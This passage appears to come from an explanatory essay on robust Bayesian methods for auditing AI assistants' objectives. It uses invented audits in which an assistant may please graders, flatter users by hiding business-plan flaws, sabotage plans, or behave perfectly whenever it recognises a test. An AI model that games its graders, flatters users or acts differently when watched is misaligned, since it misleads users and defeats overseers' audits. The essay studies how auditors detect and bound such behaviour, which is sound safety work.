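P is the sum of the products for the objectives that make the claim true, and M is the sum of all the products. L₁ is the highest probability of the evidence under any objective that makes the claim true, and L₂ is the highest under any objective that makes it false. For the claim "follows written rules", the formulas give a range of 52.9% to 63.0%.

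An auditor who fails the assistant only when grader-pleasing is more likely than not would pass it under every prior in this class. If the threshold is 10% instead, the assistant passes under the base prior but fails under some priors in the class once ε reaches about 4.3%.

The loose 10% could also go to an objective that nobody listed. If that objective predicted the reply with certainty, its posterior could be as high as 0.1 / (0.378 + 0.1) = 21%. After five such replies it could be 77%, because an objective constructed to predict whatever the assistant did gains on the listed objectives every time. The auditor can therefore bound the probability of an unlisted objective only by making an assumption about how well it could predict the evidence.

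### Other prior classes

When experts are confident about which objectives are more plausible but unsure by how much, a density-ratio class describes their uncertainty better than contamination does, though contamination is easy to explain. The class includes every prior under which the odds between any two objectives are within a set factor, such as 2, of the base odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two objectives by the same amount under every prior, so in this example each objective's posterior odds stay within a factor of 2 of their value under the base prior, whatever the evidence. More data can move this range but can't reduce the ratio between its highest and lowest odds.

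Experts who give only a few quantiles specify much less about the prior. A quantile class fixes the probability of each interval, or each group of objectives, but allows any distribution within it. In the example, a panel might agree on 40% for following rules and 60% for the other two objectives together, with no view on how to divide the 60%.

| Prior class | Prior for "pleases its graders" | Posterior |
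|---|---|---|
| Base prior only | 10% | 7.1% |
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 9% to 19% | 6.2% to 14.0% |
| Density ratio, factor of 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 3.7% to 13.3% |
| Group probabilities fixed at 40% and 60% | 0% to 60% | 0% to 42.9% |

Whether a verdict is robust can also depend on the class of priors. "Follows written rules" stays above 50% throughout the contamination class but ranges from 40% to 73% in the density-ratio class.

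Quantile classes can produce wide ranges for continuous quantities. For example, the expert's lower and upper quartiles for how often the assistant chooses the flattering reply were 60% and 80%. If the assistant then chooses flattery ten times out of ten, and the expert's prior spreads the probability evenly within each interval, the probability that the true rate is above 80% rises from 25% to 85%. Across the whole quantile class, that updated probability ranges from 33% to 99%. The 33% comes from a prior that puts all the top interval's probability just above 80% and all the middle interval's probability at exactly 80%.

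No expert believes that, so it seems reasonable to exclude such spikes. Berger and Berliner also consider narrower classes in which the contamination must be symmetric with a single peak, or the resulting prior must have a single peak. These conditions make sense for a rate or a reward weight, but they don't apply to a list of objectives with no natural order, where the auditor needs another reason to leave a prior out.

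### Power-scaling as a quick check

A full search over priors can take a lot of compute when the reward has thousands of weights. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that takes less. The auditor raises the prior to a power close to 1 and measures how much the posterior changes. Powers above 1 strengthen the prior, and powers below 1 weaken it. In the three-objective example, increasing the power from 0.8 to 1.25 lowers the posterior probability of "pleases its graders" from 9.4% to 5.1%.

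The check doesn't require a new fit. The auditor takes samples from the existing posterior and gives each one a weight:

weight of a sample = (its prior density)^(power − 1)

Raising a Gaussian prior to a power divides its standard deviation by the square root of that power. An auditor could use this to test how much the width σ₀ matters in an audit like Bou and colleagues'. With thousands of reward weights, a handful of samples might get nearly all the importance weight, but the method includes a diagnostic for unreliable estimates.

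Power-scaling misses some changes to the prior that matter for audits. Power-scaling alone can't move the centre of a Gaussian prior, so it wouldn't show what happens if flattery is more plausible than courtesy. An objective with a prior of zero stays at zero. A uniform prior also stays the same. If an auditor gives "be helpful" and "look helpful to the grader" 50% each, and both predict all the replies equally well, the posterior for each is 50% at every power. The check would show no sensitivity to the prior, even though the 50% comes entirely from the prior.

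Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result rules out only sensitivity to this kind of change. They also caution against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop.

### The part of the prior that evidence can't revise

An auditor needs to choose the class of priors more carefully when dealing with the identified set. If helping users and pleasing graders predict the same replies in every test the auditor can run, as they did for the reply above, evidence can change the combined 60% that the prior gives these two objectives, but not the 5-to-1 ratio between them.

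*Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows how a single prior can mislead. With enough data, the Bayesian interval it produces excludes parts of the estimated identified set, while a conventional confidence interval extends slightly beyond that set.

The courtesy and flattery weights illustrate the Bayesian half of this result. Suppose the data show that the two add up to 2, and the auditor assumes that neither is negative. The flattery weight could then be anything from 0 to 2. With a uniform prior over that range, a 90% interval might run from 0.1 to 1.9, which excludes 0.05 even though it fits the data just as well as 1. A prior concentrated around 1 would give a much shorter interval from the same data. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the interval together with the estimated identified set and information about the part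 of the prior that the data cannot revise.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, vary only the part that evidence can't revise. They keep one prior for how probable each group of indistinguishable possibilities is, and allow every possible division within a group. The bounds then take a simple form:

lowest probability = posterior probability of the groups where every member makes the claim true

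highest probability = posterior probability of the groups where at least one member does

Suppose the auditor collects ten replies, each twice as probable if the AI's objective is to help users or to please graders as it is if the objective is to follow rules. The odds that the objective is one of the first two rise to (0.6/0.4) × 2¹⁰, or 1,536 to 1. Suppose also, as before, that a helpful assistant would admit a hidden failure 90% of the time when nobody could check, and that one trying to look helpful would admit it 30% of the time.

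| Claim | With the 5-to-1 split | With every possible split |
|---|---|---|
| It follows written rules | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| It helps users or pleases graders | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| It pleases its graders | 16.7% | 0% to 99.93% |
| It would admit a hidden failure | About 80% | About 30% to 90% |

The range of verdicts is narrow for claims about whole groups but covers almost everything from 0 to 1 for claims that pick out one member of a group. The range for the prediction in the last row is between these in width, because even an assistant that only wants to please graders would sometimes admit the failure.

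An auditor can still use behaviour to rule out an objective by ruling out the whole group it belongs to. If each of the ten replies had favoured following rules by 2 to 1, the probability of grader-pleasing would have been between 0% and 0.15%.

The same bounds apply to reward weights. In the earlier example, the total of the two weights was estimated at 2, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and an equal-variance prior gave a 76% probability that the weight on flattery was above 0.5. If every division of the total is possible, that probability can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. But the probability that the weight on flattery is at most 2.3 is still at least 98%, because that claim holds however the total is divided.

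Keeping a single prior for the revisable part is reasonable when there is a lot of evidence, because the prior's effect fades, but it hasn't faded after only one reply. In the original example, the method would give exactly 57.1% for following rules and up to 42.9% for pleasing graders. If the auditor also allows 10% contamination in the group probabilities, following rules gets 52.9% to 63.0% and pleasing graders gets up to 47.1%.

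Giacomini and colleagues add that the data may not be informative about a claim even when its posterior differs from its prior, because an objective's probability can rise or fall with the probability of its group.

### Bounding how often a system misbehaves

Sometimes an auditor wants to put an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour instead of choosing between objectives. Some engineers who assess safety-critical software use conservative Bayesian inference for the same problem. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that makes the system look worst. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

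Suppose an auditor has good grounds to be 90% confident that a system misbehaves in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. The system then completes 1,000 independent trials without misbehaving. How confident can the auditor now be that it misbehaves in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks?

A system with rate x passes all the trials with probability (1 − x)^1000. The auditor looks for the least favourable prior in two steps:

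- The 90% has to be somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. The worst place is 0.0001, where a clean record is least likely.
- The other 10% can be anywhere above 0.0001. At 0.001 or below, it would make the claim true. Far above 0.001, the clean record would nearly rule it out. The worst place is therefore just above 0.001.

Bayes' rule then gives:

(0.9 × 0.9999^1000) / (0.9 × 0.9999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) = 0.8143 / (0.8143 + 0.0368) = 95.7%

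Before the trials, the worst-case confidence was 90%, so most of the 95.7% came from the prior. A weaker starting belief makes a large difference:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.0001 | Worst-case confidence in at most 0.001 after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 830 |
| 50% | 71.1% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for cars. To claim with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a conventional analysis needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method needs 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if that starting confidence is 10%.

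No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the original belief. If the auditor wants to claim a rate of at most 0.00005, the worst-case prior puts the entire 90% at 0.0001, and confidence in the claim is zero after any number of clean trials. A smooth prior would give higher confidence, but only because of its shape below 0.0001, which nobody justified.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the shape of a prior can affect the amount of evidence required. Under a uniform prior, software needs 4,602 failure-free runs to support a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. When they kept only the probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three intervals, and assumed the least favorable distribution within each, the requirement rose to 46,861 runs.

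**Each claim has its own worst-case prior.** Putting the doubtful 10% at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.001 makes the prior more pessimistic, but it would leave the auditor more confident after 1,000 clean trials. Those trials almost rule out a rate of 0.01, so confidence in a rate of at most 0.001 would rise to 99.9995%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that naive attempts at caution can cause overconfidence in this way.

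A claim about future behaviour has a different worst-case prior. For "the next 1,000 trials will also be clean", the worst place for the 10% is about 0.0008, and the worst-case probability is 88.1%. An auditor who makes several claims has to repeat the search for each one.

The auditor also has to redo the search if the system misbehaves. If one of the 1,000 trials goes wrong, the worst place for the 90% becomes as close to zero as the auditor's beliefs allow, because a nearly perfect system would hardly ever fail. If the auditor has ruled out rates below one in a million, the worst-case confidence in a rate of at most 0.001 falls from 95.7% to 2.4%. It falls to zero if the auditor hasn't ruled out a rate of zero.

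That result follows from how little the auditor claimed to know, even though it looks far too harsh. Anyone who finds 2.4% too low must believe something more about the range from 0 to 0.0001, and can add that belief to the calculation if they can justify it.

**If the system behaves differently when tested, the calculation fails.** The formula assumes that the system misbehaves at the same rate in trials as in use. Suppose instead that the bad systems, the ones in the doubtful 10%, recognise every test and behave perfectly in it. They would pass all 1,000 trials with certainty instead of 37% of the time, and the worst-case confidence would be:

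0.8143 / (0.8143 + 0.1) = 89.1%

This is slightly lower than the auditor's initial 90%. After 10,000 clean trials it would be 77%, because an honest system with a slip rate of 0.0001 would probably have slipped at least once by then.

Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper extends the method to systems whose failure rate changes when they move to a new environment. It uses a joint prior over the old and new rates, so an auditor could treat testing and use as two environments. However, the auditor would have to justify a belief about how the two rates are related, and can't do so from clean trials. Santos-Grueiro's limit on the difference between tests and use is also little help at this scale, because keeping the difference below 0.001 would require the information about being tested to be below 0.0000005 bits.

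Salako and Muhammad report that, in earlier work, even small departures from the assumption that trials are independent significantly affected conservative results. An auditor who runs a thousand variations of one prompt should expect such departures.

The records can be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs which record a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. A log that counts needless refusals and sabotage as the same kind of failure would have this problem.

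### Can tiny changes to the assumptions produce any answer?

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan show in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) that, under some conditions, arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model of the data can move a posterior value as far as its range allows. This happens with continuous quantities when the analyst has specified only finite information about them, such as the large but finite number of moments described in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013).

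A simplified example shows how this could happen in an audit. A particular 20-word reply might have a probability of one in a billion billion under any objective. Suppose the auditor admits that each objective's predictions could be off by a tenth of a percentage point in total. An error that size could raise the probability of this exact reply to 0.001 under "pleases its graders" and lower it to zero under "helps users", or the reverse, so the Bayes factor could take any value from zero to infinity.

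If the auditor records only whether the reply hid the flaw, the same error barely changes the Bayes factor. With probabilities of 60% and 10%, it stays between 5.93 and 6.07. Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. That condition holds for an audit with a short list of objectives and a few categories of reply, but it may not hold for one that models the full text of replies.

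In a later post under the same title, Owhadi and Scovel explain that the trouble comes from choosing the worst prior after seeing the data. Such a prior can make the observed data extremely improbable. Requiring every model to give the data a reasonable probability restores robustness, but if the requirement is too strict, the analyst can't learn anything.

The statistician Christian Hennig objected in the comments that the harmful priors look silly, so a sensible Bayesian would avoid them. Owhadi and Scovel partly agreed. If the range of possible parameters is bounded and the model is correct, a prior that gives some probability to every neighbourhood is safe in their later, large-sample sense of robustness. But they replied that if the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible prior may not be safe. Auditors' behavioural models are always at least slightly wrong, so Hennig's argument offers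 them little reassurance. Coarse categories protect them better, though with some loss of detail.

### Can evidence make the range wider?

A new piece of evidence can widen the range of verdicts whatever the result, an effect statisticians call dilation. Suppose everyone agrees there is a 50% chance that an assistant's objective is to please graders and a 50% chance that it is to help. Researchers have found an internal pattern that appears in half of all such models, but they don't know how common it is in each group. If a share t of grader-pleasers have the pattern, then a share 1 − t of helpers have it. The probability that the assistant is a grader-pleaser then changes from 50% to t if the auditor finds the pattern, and to 1 − t if not. Since t could be anything from 0 to 1, the auditor's range widens from exactly 50% to anywhere between 0% and 100% in either case.

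The wide range correctly reflects that nobody knows how to interpret the reading. Some people still see it as a reason to reject sets of priors, because it seems perverse that an auditor could do better by not looking. The auditor could first measure t on models with planted objectives, or decide in advance to ignore the pattern.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) examines when it makes sense to update every prior and then act on the worst case. In one example, a policy's effect is equally likely to be between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3, and the decision-maker is sure that it averages exactly zero, so approving the policy has an expected effect of zero. A perfectly accurate study will show which range is correct. The worst case is −3 if the effect is negative and 1 if it is positive, an average of −1. A cautious decision-maker who plans to consult the study therefore rates approving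 the policy regardless of the result lower than one who doesn't, although neither has learned anything yet.

Lim proves that this inconsistency disappears only if the ambiguity is confined to groups that the data can't separate. Giacomini and Kitagawa's class of priors meets this condition, but a belief that links the groups, such as the zero average, can violate it. In such cases Lim favours choosing the decision rule before seeing the data, based on how it performs in the worst case over the original priors. An auditor would therefore decide in advance which results lead to a pass.

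### What if the class is so wide that nothing follows?

Economists have argued about how to report results across many priors since the early 1980s, when Edward Leamer urged researchers to report the most extreme estimates that a wide class of priors could produce. Critics replied that the range was often too wide to be useful, and that the extremes could come from assumptions nobody would defend.

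Leamer's early work used Gaussian priors whose variance could change. In the courtesy and flattery example, an equal-variance prior splits the total weight of 2 equally, giving 1 to each. If the two variances can take any positive values, the estimated weight on flattery can be anything between 0 and 2. If neither variance can be more than four times the other, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6. As critics point out, the range depends heavily on the limit the auditor sets for this ratio, but an auditor who uses only the equal-variance prior also makes this choice, implicitly, by fixing the ratio at 1.

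Bonhomme (2019) points out in *Discussion of "Estimation under Ambiguity"* that researchers often add prior information because the data alone are not informative enough, so a method that removes it may leave them unable to conclude anything.

The paper he was discussing, *Estimation under Ambiguity* by Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), proposes a compromise. It sets a benchmark for the unrevisable part of the prior and allows only priors within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. With a benchmark of 16.7% for grader-pleasing within the pair and a limit of 0.1, the range is about 3% to 35% instead of 0% to 100%. A limit of 0.1 is hard to judge directly, so the researchers suggest working backwards from a range that experts can judge. An auditor might ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible share of similar assistants that aim to please graders, then choose the limit that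 gives that range.

The width of the range also depends on the evidence. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) studied a model of the oil market with a rich set of restrictions on how supply and demand shocks behave. Their conclusions were broadly robust to the part of the prior that data cannot revise, because the restrictions left it little influence.

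An auditor can get a similar effect from a test that separates the objectives. Suppose the assistant admits a hidden failure in all three trials, believing that nobody can check. Each admission is three times as probable from a helpful assistant as from one that wants to please graders, so the probability that it wants to please graders falls from a range of 3% to 35% to a range of 0.1% to 2%. If the assistant had guessed that someone was checking, the range would not have changed, because both kinds of assistant would have been equally likely to admit the failure.

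## How should an audit report a verdict that depends on the prior?

An auditor who has calculated a range of posteriors still has to explain it to whoever decides whether to release the system. Statisticians, forensic scientists and drug regulators have each developed ways to report such results, but each method omits something.

Suppose an auditor shows an assistant 20 flawed business plans from users who plainly hope for praise, and 20 from users who ask for blunt criticism. The assistant hides the flaw from 11 users in the first group and 2 in the second. It may be trying to win approval, or it may have picked up a habit of praise from its training examples. The auditor tests copies trained to have each trait. Both hide the flaw from hopeful users 60% of the time, so those replies don't favour either explanation. When users ask for criticism, the approval-seeking copy hides the flaw 10%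 of the time and the habitual one 30%. The Bayes factor in favour of approval-seeking is therefore:

(0.1/0.3)² × (0.9/0.7)¹⁸ ≈ 10

### The break-even prior

| Prior for approval-seeking | Posterior |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 71.4% |

The break-even prior is the one that puts the posterior exactly on the decision threshold, here 9.1% for a threshold of 50%. The general formula is:

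break-even prior odds = odds at the threshold / Bayes factor

With a threshold of 10%, the break-even odds are (1/9)/10, or a prior of 1.1%.

Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace this way of running Bayes' rule backwards to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1950 he applied it to extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics would never agree on a prior. The method shows each side what prior it has to justify. If someone guesses 20 random digits in a row correctly, the evidence favours ESP by 10²⁰ to 1, so anyone who still thinks ESP unlikely must have started with odds below 1 in 10²⁰. After three correct guesses, starting odds below 1 in 1,000 are enough to still think it unlikely.

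Good also used imaginary results to find out what someone's prior was. An auditor could ask a panel member how many hidden flaws it would take to bring them to even odds. If each hidden flaw has a Bayes factor of 6, as in the original business-plan example, someone who answers "three" has prior odds of 1 to 216, a probability of about 0.5%.

Some statisticians object that reversing Bayes' rule invites cheating, because an analyst can start from the desired conclusion and pick the prior that produces it. Held and colleagues reply that the analyst still has to show that the resulting prior is reasonable. A report that gives only the break-even prior is weak because it skips this step. Whether a 9.1% prior is a low bar, for example, depends on how often ordinary training produces approval-seekers.

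### A Bayes factor on its own

Forensic scientists often report only the strength of the evidence and leave the prior to the court. UK guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, says that experts evaluating evidence for two opposing accounts typically express their conclusions as a likelihood ratio, in numbers or words. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) cites a suggested wording in which the witness tells the jury that, whatever the odds were on the other evidence, "my evidence makes them R times higher".

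An audit can report the likelihood ratio and let readers apply their own priors, which may differ between a developer, a regulator and a customer. This works best when each hypothesis makes one definite prediction. *Strength of forensic evidence for composite hypotheses* (2018) notes that in simple cases the ratio doesn't depend on the prior odds, so an expert can report it without knowing them.

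Broad hypotheses are harder. Suppose the auditor compares approval-seeking with "anything else", which includes plain helpfulness as well as the habit of praise. A copy trained only to help hides the flaw 10% of the time from either kind of user. Against that copy, the Bayes factor for approval-seeking is:

(0.6/0.1)¹¹ × (0.4/0.9)⁹ ≈ 245,000

The Bayes factor comparing the hypothesis with "anything else" could be any number from 10 to 245,000, depending on how the auditor divides the alternative's prior probability between habit and helpfulness. An even split gives about 20. In the shutdown dispute, 1,000 compliant episodes also gave very different Bayes factors depending on how often auditors assumed a survival drive would act. If a report gives only a single number for a broad hypothesis, readers can't see the prior it depends on.

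Courts have faced this problem too. *Forensic identification* (2012) describes a case in which one version of the likelihood ratio depends on the court's own prior probabilities, so the expert can't calculate it alone. Another version avoids this by treating less of the information as evidence, but the court must then know which prior to combine with it.

Forensic publications also disagree about whether one person can adopt another's likelihood ratio. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls the likelihood-ratio framework the logically correct one for interpreting evidence. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that the ratio is a personal judgement, and that Bayesian theory gives a juror no reason to adopt the expert's.

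The invented audit partly supports the objection. If the 30% came from 100 runs of the habitual copy, the true rate could easily be between 21% and 39%. The Bayes factor would be 2.4 at the lower rate and 72 at the upper, which would put the break-even prior anywhere from 30% down to 1.4%. "The Bayes factor is 10" summarizes the calculation fairly, but readers need the counts behind the 10% and the 30% to decide how far to trust it.

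### Named priors, as in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have long reported one trial under several priors. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review of health technology assessment, describes a Bayesian analysis as "a transformation from initial to final opinion" rather than a single correct answer.

*Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation* (Spiegelhalter, 2004) explains how to construct the two most useful priors. A sceptical prior is centred on no effect, with perhaps a 5% chance that the benefit is as large as the trial's designers hoped. An enthusiastic prior is centred on that hoped-for benefit, with perhaps a 5% chance that the treatment does harm. Researchers stop a trial with a positive result when the data would persuade the sceptic, and with a negative result when the data would persuade the enthusiast.

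He illustrates this with CHART, a radiotherapy schedule of three small doses a day with no weekend breaks. In 1992, early results for lung cancer suggested it cut the death rate by 45%. The sceptical analysis put the reduction at 21%. By 1996, with many more deaths recorded, the trial's own estimate had shrunk to 24%, while the sceptical one was 19%. The sceptical prior made the estimate steadier, although a single trial can't show how often that happens.

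Spiegelhalter then worked backwards from the result to the prior, as Good had done. To find the final result unconvincing, someone would have had to be nearly certain beforehand that CHART changed the death rate by no more than about 15% in either direction. He judged that much scepticism unreasonable.

A treatment can also fail under every prior considered. In *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994) describe a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. Ten specialists had on average given the therapy a 26% chance of being worthwhile, and a second prior, drawn from earlier trials, was much more pessimistic. After 59 deaths, the chance was 0.4% even under the specialists' prior, and the trial stopped recruiting.

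The FDA, the US drug regulator, says in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) that sceptical priors haven't been standard practice in drug development but could be appropriate, for instance after several related drugs have failed. It also asks companies to plan analyses with a range of reasonable alternative priors.

An auditor who borrows this method should call the two priors "trusting" and "suspicious", because a "sceptic" might doubt either that the assistant is safe or that anything is wrong with it. Suppose the trusting prior gives approval-seeking a probability of 1% and the suspicious prior gives it 20%. The trusting reader would end above 50% only if the Bayes factor were over 99, and the suspicious reader would end below 50% only if it were under 4. The observed Bayes factor of 10 therefore leaves the trusting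 reader below 50% and the suspicious reader above it.

*Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* says that a completed trial should have enough data to convince both optimists and pessimists. An audit may never convince both if the candidate objectives predict the same behaviour in every available test.

Named priors are easy to understand, but readers can tell little about a prior's strength from its name. *Bayesian analysis of a mastitis control plan* applied several priors to one trial of a programme to reduce udder infections in cows. A "sceptical" prior halved the estimated effect, and a "very sceptical" one cut it to a fifth. An audit report should therefore give the numbers next to the names and say who might hold such a view.

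### A table of every combination

An auditor can vary the features and behavioural model as well as the prior, repeating the audit under every reasonable combination of the three. Psychologists call this a "multiverse analysis", and they call a graph that sorts the results by size a "specification curve".

In the table below, the auditor either records what each user asked for or pools all 40 replies. The behavioural model assumes that a habit of praise hides the flaw from users who ask for criticism either 30% or 20% of the time. The trained copy hid it 30% of the time, and the lower rate is included because a habit acquired by accident might be weaker.

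| Features | Habit's assumed rate | Bayes factor | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request recorded | 30% | 10 | 9.2% | 34.5% | 71.4% |
| User's request recorded | 20% | 2.1 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 34.4% |
| All replies pooled | 30% | 3.5 | 3.4% | 15.6% | 46.7% |
| All replies pooled | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

Of the assumptions varied in the table, the prior has the largest effect. Raising it from 1% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 25. Starting from the top row, changing the behavioural model divides the odds by about 5, and pooling the replies divides them by about 3. If the auditor had reported only the top row, readers would not have known that a modest change in the habit's rate could bring every posterior below 50%.

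Counting cells can overstate the evidence against approval-seeking. Approval-seeking is below 50% in 11 of the 12 cells, but six of those cells come from pooling the replies, which discards the information that best separates the two explanations. If the auditor added a third feature set that recorded only the length of each reply, and length had nothing to do with either explanation, the count would rise to 17 out of 18 without any new evidence about approval.

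Counting specifications gives a bad one the same weight as a good one. An auditor can avoid this by excluding specifications for reasons written down in advance, such as failing to tell the trained copies apart. The remaining specifications still all use the same 40 replies, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

### A report page for an invented audit

These formats work better together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit reports follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. A page for the business-plan audit might look like this:

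| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.1 of the assistant, in its ordinary chat settings |
| Question | Why does it hide serious flaws in business plans? |
| Assurance | The auditor ran all the trials; the developer supplied the trained copies |
| Evidence | It hid the flaw from 11 of 20 users hoping for praise and 2 of 20 asking for criticism |
| Probability of the evidence, relative to a habit of praise | Winning approval 10; habit of praise 1; helping 0.00004; making plans fail, almost 0 |
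| Defensible priors | Helping 50% to 95%; making plans fail at most 1%; of the remainder, 1% to 20% for winning approval and the rest for habit |
| Most sensitive modelling choice | If a habit hides the flaw from 20% of users who ask for criticism instead of 30%, approval-seeking falls to between 2% and 34% |
| Lapses when | The developer changes the model or its standing instructions, or new tests change the copies' rates |

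| Claim | Posterior range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is not simply trying to help | At least 99.9% | Holds for all defensible priors |
| It is trying to win approval | 9.2% to 71.4% | Depends on the prior |
| It is trying to make users' plans fail | Below 0.1% | Excluded for all defensible priors |

Here a claim "holds" if its posterior probability is at least 95% under every prior, and is "excluded" if it is at most 5% under every prior. All other claims go in the middle group, and the auditor has to print the range of probabilities for each. A claim that ended between 40% and 45% would also be in this group, but the problem would be weak evidence, and the auditor should say so.

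An audit should be careful about calling an objective "excluded". In 2025 ISO, the international standards body, published a forensic standard on interpreting evidence. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, criticise it for letting examiners state a conclusion as certain because they judge that the observations could not have arisen any other way. The invented audit rules out sabotage because a copy trained to sabotage plans hid the flaw from 90% of users of both kinds, whereas the assistant told 18 of the 20 users who asked for criticism about it. But a saboteur that chose when to hide flaws could have produced the same record. The formula gives sabotage a probability far below 0.1%, but reporting that figure would suggest that the auditor had considered every kind of saboteur.

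### What to fix before the data arrive

Bayes' rule doesn't require auditors to choose the prior before seeing the data. Spiegelhalter quotes the statistician David Cox, who pointed out that "prior" refers to a state of evidence, not a time, but who also warned of considerable dangers in choosing a prior after seeing the data. Fixing the prior in advance keeps auditors from adjusting it to favor a particular verdict.

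Before the first trial, the auditor should write down the candidate objectives, the features, the behavioural models and the expected rates under each objective. The same document should give the range of priors with reasons, the number of trials, the stopping rule, how to classify ambiguous replies, and the limits for "holds" and "excluded". In its draft, the FDA also asks companies to list any sources they left out of a prior and explain why, and to include evidence that suggests scepticism. That would be useful in an audit, because a developer could easily remember only the models that turned out well.

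Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026), propose that the analyst should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to assess how much it influenced the result. They add that the model of the data matters just as much as the prior, and that either may need revising once the data arrive. An auditor who revises either one should publish the verdicts with and without the revision.

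Thresholds can change for good reasons too. Before the CHART trial, doctors wanted a 13.5-point improvement in survival before they would switch treatments. When the side effects and inconvenience turned out milder than expected, the monitoring committee considered a gain of 7 points instead. That change was reasonable because it reflected new information about the treatment's burden on patients. If an auditor relaxed a threshold because the assistant had narrowly failed, readers would be right to object.

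The auditor can also check how surprising the data are under each prior. The software paper *bayprior* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment worked for 45% of patients, while the sceptical prior was centred on 20%. The check flagged mild conflict (p = 0.026), which the paper treats as expected because the sceptical prior was included as a stress test. An auditor who dropped every prior that conflicted with the data would lose the views that the report was meant to test.

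### What to release

Readers who disagree with all the listed priors should be able to use their own. The row of relative probabilities on the report page is enough for this. Suppose a reader gives helping 70%, winning approval 5%, habit 24% and sabotage 1%. They multiply each prior by its relative probability and divide by the total:

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.00004) = 0.50 / 0.74 = 68%

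Readers who doubt the relative probabilities also need the counts for each condition, the transcripts with the auditor's classification of each reply, any abandoned or failed runs, the results from the trained copies, and the code. Someone who thinks a habit of praise would show itself 25% of the time can then redo the whole calculation with that figure.

Publishing the exact prompts might let a developer train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarised or redacted report and giving the full one to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A redacted report could normally keep the counts and relative probabilities, because they reveal little about the prompts.

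### When the verdict depends on the prior

A decision-maker may not need to settle on a prior. In the invented audit, the choice is whether to release the assistant or hold it back. If releasing an approval-seeker would do r times as much harm as holding back an assistant that merely has a habit of praise, holding makes sense when the posterior odds of approval-seeking are above 1/r. Across the defensible priors, those odds range from 0.10 to 2.5, so every prior leads to holding if r is above 9.9 and to release if r is below 0.4. The prior affects the decision only when r is between those values.

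Spiegelhalter and colleagues left such losses out of their analysis of trials because they thought the consequences of stopping a trial were too uncertain to quantify meaningfully. The FDA's draft, however, allows companies to propose success criteria that minimise expected loss. An auditor can avoid part of the difficulty by reporting the two values of r at which the prior starts and stops mattering. A regulator may find it easier to say that a miss is "at least ten times worse" than to give an exact figure.

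When r falls in between, a cautious decision-maker might choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected harm. If the harm from holding an innocent assistant is set to 1, the expected harm is at most 0.714 × r for release and at most 0.908 for holding. The decision-maker would therefore hold the assistant whenever r is above about 1.3.

Another rule is to minimize the largest regret, meaning how much worse a choice is than the best available one. For each prior, the decision-maker finds the gap between each action's expected loss and that of the better action, then chooses the action whose largest gap across the priors is smaller. Under this rule, the decision-maker holds the assistant only when r is above about 1.5. If r is 1.4, this rule leads to release and the other cautious rule leads to holding, so "choose for the worst case" is incomplete unless it specifies which rule to use.

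Both rules also depend heavily on the most extreme priors. If the panel admitted one more expert, who gave approval-seeking a 60% prior, the top of the range would rise from 71% to 94%. The worst-case rule would then hold the assistant even if the two errors were about equally bad. Anyone who uses these rules has to be strict about which priors count as defensible.

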